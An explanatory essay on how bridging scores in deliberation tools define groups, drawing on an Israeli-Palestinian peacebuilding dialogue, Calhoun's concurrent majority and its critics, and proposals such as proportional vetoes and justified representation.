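Suppose two equal sides in a war vote on 100 statements. Ten of these divide people by side, and the other 90 divide them in ways unrelated to side. If a proposal has 95% approval on one side and 20% on the other, the lower of the two groups' approval rates is 20% on the first ten splits and 57.5% on the other 90, for an average of about 54%. A proposal with 53% approval on both sides averages 53%, so it ranks lower even though it is the only one of the two with a majority on each side.

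Blair and colleagues say their measure deliberately ignores what statements are about and doesn't distinguish between sources of disagreement. They rely on moderators to remove off-topic statements, so the moderators still have to judge which divides are relevant, but they do so by accepting or rejecting statements instead of naming groups.

### Choosing sides in a conflict

The project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders started from a known divide, so it didn't need an algorithm to find one. The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders, ran the project with a team of researchers from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* explains how the team decided what counted as a side.

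The team chose three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. A two-way division between Israelis and Palestinians had seemed the obvious choice, but the team feared it would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side. Each group held its own dialogue before a joint one with about 120 people, so the groups were defined before anyone cast a joint vote.

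The team wanted every side to have equal influence, whatever its size. It could have limited the number of participants from larger sides, but it thought turning people away would be unfair, so it used scores that give each side equal weight. One of them, the Dowdall score, gives a statement 1 point when someone ranks it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The team averaged these points within each side, then averaged the three results.

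Even when every side has equal influence, a statement's score depends on how many sides there are. Suppose a statement averages 0.9 points among Israeli Jews and 0.3 in each of the other two groups. Its score is 0.5 with three sides, but 0.6 if the other two groups count as one side. Minimum-group approval avoids this problem when the merged groups have the same approval rate.

Minimum-group approval caused problems earlier, when the team was picking promising statements from participants' answers. If the groups include segments by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the main conflict can fail because of low approval in one segment. That low approval may be a prediction error, because Remesh predicts many of the votes.

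Requiring approval from more, smaller groups can make a statement much more likely to fail by chance. Suppose each of 120 people has an 80% chance of approving a statement, regardless of side or age, and the statement needs 70% approval in every group to pass. With three sides of 40 people each, it fails about 12% of the time. Adding eight age segments of 15 people each raises this to at least 76%.

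The team therefore made a second list of statements using the Community Notes model, which separates a statement's slant from its general level of support. The team accepted statements close to a slant of 0 and a support level of 2. For example, a statement with a slant of 0.3 and a support level of 1.6 is 0.5 away from that point. The team kept statements that appeared on either list.

This made sense because the two measures have different weaknesses. With the minimum, one wrong estimate for a small segment can give a statement a low score. The Community Notes model is less sensitive to a single segment, but the main disagreement it finds among peacebuilders might have little to do with nationality. Accepting statements from either list made this stage lenient, but a stricter test followed. A language model turned the selected statements into polished ones, reviewers from each side checked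 them, and all participants voted on the final versions, so no votes had to be predicted.

At least 92% of participants on every side agreed with a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. By the formula for the lowest possible group approval, at least 60% of any group containing a fifth of the participants must also have agreed, however that group is defined. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had 84% agreement on its least favourable side, which guarantees only 20% agreement in a group of that size. Grouping participants by religiosity, for example, could have changed whether the second statement counted as bridging, but could hardly have changed the result for the first.

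Outsiders can't check this because the team published only scores that combine the sides, to make it harder for anyone to use the results to sow division. The participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so the figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

### Groups fixed in advance and groups found in votes

When organisers fix the groups in advance, participants know whom to blame for a bad choice. The result is also easier to understand, since "92% on every side" means more to most people than "92% in every cluster". But organisers may overlook a divide, and some people won't fit any of the groups. A fixed group can also hide disagreement among its members, such as between religious and secular people on one side.

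Grouping people by their votes can reveal divides that the organisers didn't expect, without asking anyone about their religion or nationality. However, it also gives power to any set of people who vote alike and are distinct enough to be detected, whatever unites them. Ovadya and Thorburn mention the view that some divides shouldn't be bridged, because one of the groups is abhorrent or doesn't respect human rights. Clustering can't identify such a group, so a score based on it would give that group the same say as any other.

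Fixed groups also conflict with anonymity, one of the three conditions behind mean-split scores. Anonymity requires that the score not depend on who cast which ballot, and Blair and colleagues link it to the principle of "one person, one vote". Suppose an Israeli who approves of a statement and a Palestinian who rejects it swap ballots. Overall approval stays the same, but approval falls among Israelis and rises among Palestinians, so the minimum across groups can change. If the groups were instead clustered again from the votes, the two people would swap groups along with their ballots, and the score would stay the same. Mediators in a war have good reason to reject anonymity here, because they need to know whether Palestinians agree, not just how many people do.

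Anonymity doesn't guarantee equal influence either. If Polis finds groups of 400 and 40 people that approve a statement at the same rate, one more approval in the small group raises the product of the raw rates ten times as much as one more in the large group.

### The case for a group veto

Giving each group equal weight protects minorities from a majority that agrees across party lines. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that bridging can be too neutral, because people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided between left and right, and 25 people on each side belong to the minority. If 80% of the others and none of the minority approve of a statement hostile to the minority, it gets 76% approval on both the left and the right. If the 50 members of the minority count as a third group, the lowest approval in any group falls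 from 76% to zero.

No grouping of participants can protect people who aren't taking part. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest that bridging may need extra constraints. One option would be a list of rights that no score can override.

John C. Calhoun, a US senator and former vice-president, made the classic argument for a group veto in *A Disquisition on Government*, completed shortly before his death in 1850 and reprinted in *Union and Liberty* (1992). He thought elections protect citizens from their rulers but not from each other. Even if everyone pays the same tax rate, some people get more from public spending than they put in, and a majority can use this to enrich itself at the expense of the rest.

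Calhoun proposed that each interest that might be "unequally and injuriously affected" by a measure should either be asked for its separate consent, through its own majority, or be given a veto. He contrasted this "concurrent majority" with a "numerical majority" of the whole population. In a bridging score, overall approval above 50% is a numerical majority, and minimum-group approval above 50% is a concurrent majority.

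The quoted phrase also suggests choosing the groups by whom a proposal would hurt, such as country people who have to pay for bus lanes in town. Calhoun didn't think a government had to identify every such interest. He thought consulting only "a few great and prominent interests" would provide most of the protection, because a measure would then need such wide agreement that too few people would be left to exploit.

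A small number of people may be able to block a statement. In the Austrian conversation about energy, Polis found groups of 984 and 206 people. If a statement needs a majority in each group, 103 of the 1,190 people (9%) can block it. With a third group of 40 people, 20 would be enough.

### Its critics

In *Majority Rule versus Consensus* (2009), James Read takes Calhoun's warning about majorities seriously but argues that Calhoun's remedy is unworkable and ultimately unjust. He says that governments that need everyone's consent are better at preventing common action than at achieving common goods, and that they favour minorities in strategic positions instead of producing real consensus. Read considers modern attempts at such government in Northern Ireland, the former Yugoslavia and South Africa, as well as Calhoun's own time.

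Calhoun's politics show why it matters who counts as a group. He wanted to protect the South from a national majority, and he defended slavery. In 1850, more than half of the people in South Carolina were enslaved and had no vote. A state veto would have protected slaveholders from the rest of the country without protecting enslaved people from slaveholders.

Another criticism appears in *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government, (1848)*, a set of University of Oregon course notes. Calhoun denies that the nation has a single interest, but assumes that each group within it does and that each citizen clearly belongs to one group. His answer was that a group's members may differ in other ways but want the same things from the government, so their majority can speak for all of them.

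It is doubtful that a veto would represent the members of many groups used in bridging scores. In the Remesh dialogue about vaccine information, one answer had 46% approval in the youngest group. If every group had to reach 50% approval, this group would have vetoed the answer even though nearly half its members approved of it.

Calhoun still has defenders. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* argues that a concurrent majority could put non-discriminatory politics into practice, so that laws don't favour one coalition over another. It accepts his claim that democracy needs minorities that can check a majority.

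A low bridging score is weaker than Calhoun's veto, because it only keeps a statement off a list. The difference is smaller when the list is used directly, as it was when Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the public. A statement and its opposite can also both be left off. If 90% of group A and 20% of group B want a new road and everyone else opposes it, neither "build the road" nor "don't build the road" wins a majority in both groups. In practice, though, an empty list often favours people who benefit from the status quo.

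Calhoun believed that giving groups vetoes would lead them to compromise, because the alternative was anarchy. Polis doesn't create this pressure, since a group can reject every statement without consequences for itself. A group's members can propose a compromise but have no way to bargain over its terms.

The peacebuilders reached compromises by talking between rounds of voting. Israeli Jewish participants had said that the other side must not justify the attack of October 7th. Some people reviewing this rule worried that it would also ban explaining why the attack happened. After discussion, they agreed that calling the attack morally right was unacceptable but explaining its causes was not, a distinction that could not have come from a score.

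### Less than a veto

A group's veto can also be limited according to its size. Blair and colleagues cite the "proportional veto principle", which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. A group of 40 among 1,000 people, for example, could block about four statements out of 100. A small group can then stop the few proposals it minds most, but not everything it dislikes. This comes closer to one person, one vote, because a group's power grows with its numbers.

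Another possibility is to give minorities places on the list instead of power over other people's statements. Hafid and colleagues point out that bridging methods usually don't guarantee proportional representation. Justified representation provides this guarantee by ensuring that a large enough group with a shared view isn't shut out entirely.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) distinguishes the few "divided groups" that bridging tries to connect from the "cohesive groups" that justified representation protects. Each person belongs to exactly one divided group, while cohesive groups can overlap. The paper shows that when people fall into a few groups with similar views inside each, a ranking loses little if it must satisfy justified representation. An organiser could therefore rank statements by a bridging score and reserve a few places for minorities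 that the score would otherwise leave out. Reserved places don't protect a minority from a hostile statement that everyone else supports, so a veto may still be necessary where a proposal could do serious harm.

### Who should choose, and when?

Organisers usually know the most about what a conversation is for, but they may also want a particular outcome. Asking participants to choose the groups by majority vote would let the majority decide which minorities count. A better approach is for organisers to propose groups and give reasons, then let people from the likely sides object. Groups the organisers overlooked could ask to be included, provided they meet a minimum size that applies to every group.

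In the peacebuilding project, representatives of each side reviewed the questions, the final statements and the results, but the choice of sides isn't on the list of joint reviews. That choice is hard to review this way because the organizers have to know the sides before they can invite representatives. This is manageable in a long-running conflict. For a new issue, such as how chatbots should behave, the first list of groups is more likely to be wrong, so the chance to object to it matters more.

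The organisers should settle the groups before they see any votes. Suppose five groupings are all defensible, and a borderline statement has an even chance of passing under each one, independently of the others. Someone who chose the grouping after seeing the votes would have a 97% chance of finding at least one under which the statement passes. Real groupings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but organisers would still be tempted to choose the grouping that gave the result they wanted.

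Organisers should usually tell participants which groups will be used, because people ought to know how their votes will count. But some participants may then lie about their age or religion to join a group whose approval is hard to win. Where this is a real risk, organisers could deposit the list of groups with an outside body before voting starts and publish it when voting ends.

If software will find the groups in the votes, organisers can't name them in advance, but they can announce the rule for finding them. This should include the clustering method, the possible numbers of groups, the minimum group size and the score. Organisers can also combine the two approaches by using fixed groups for the verdict, then searching the votes for divides those groups don't capture. If the search finds a sizeable group that rejects a statement, they can report this next to the result and take the statement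 back to those people before acting on it.
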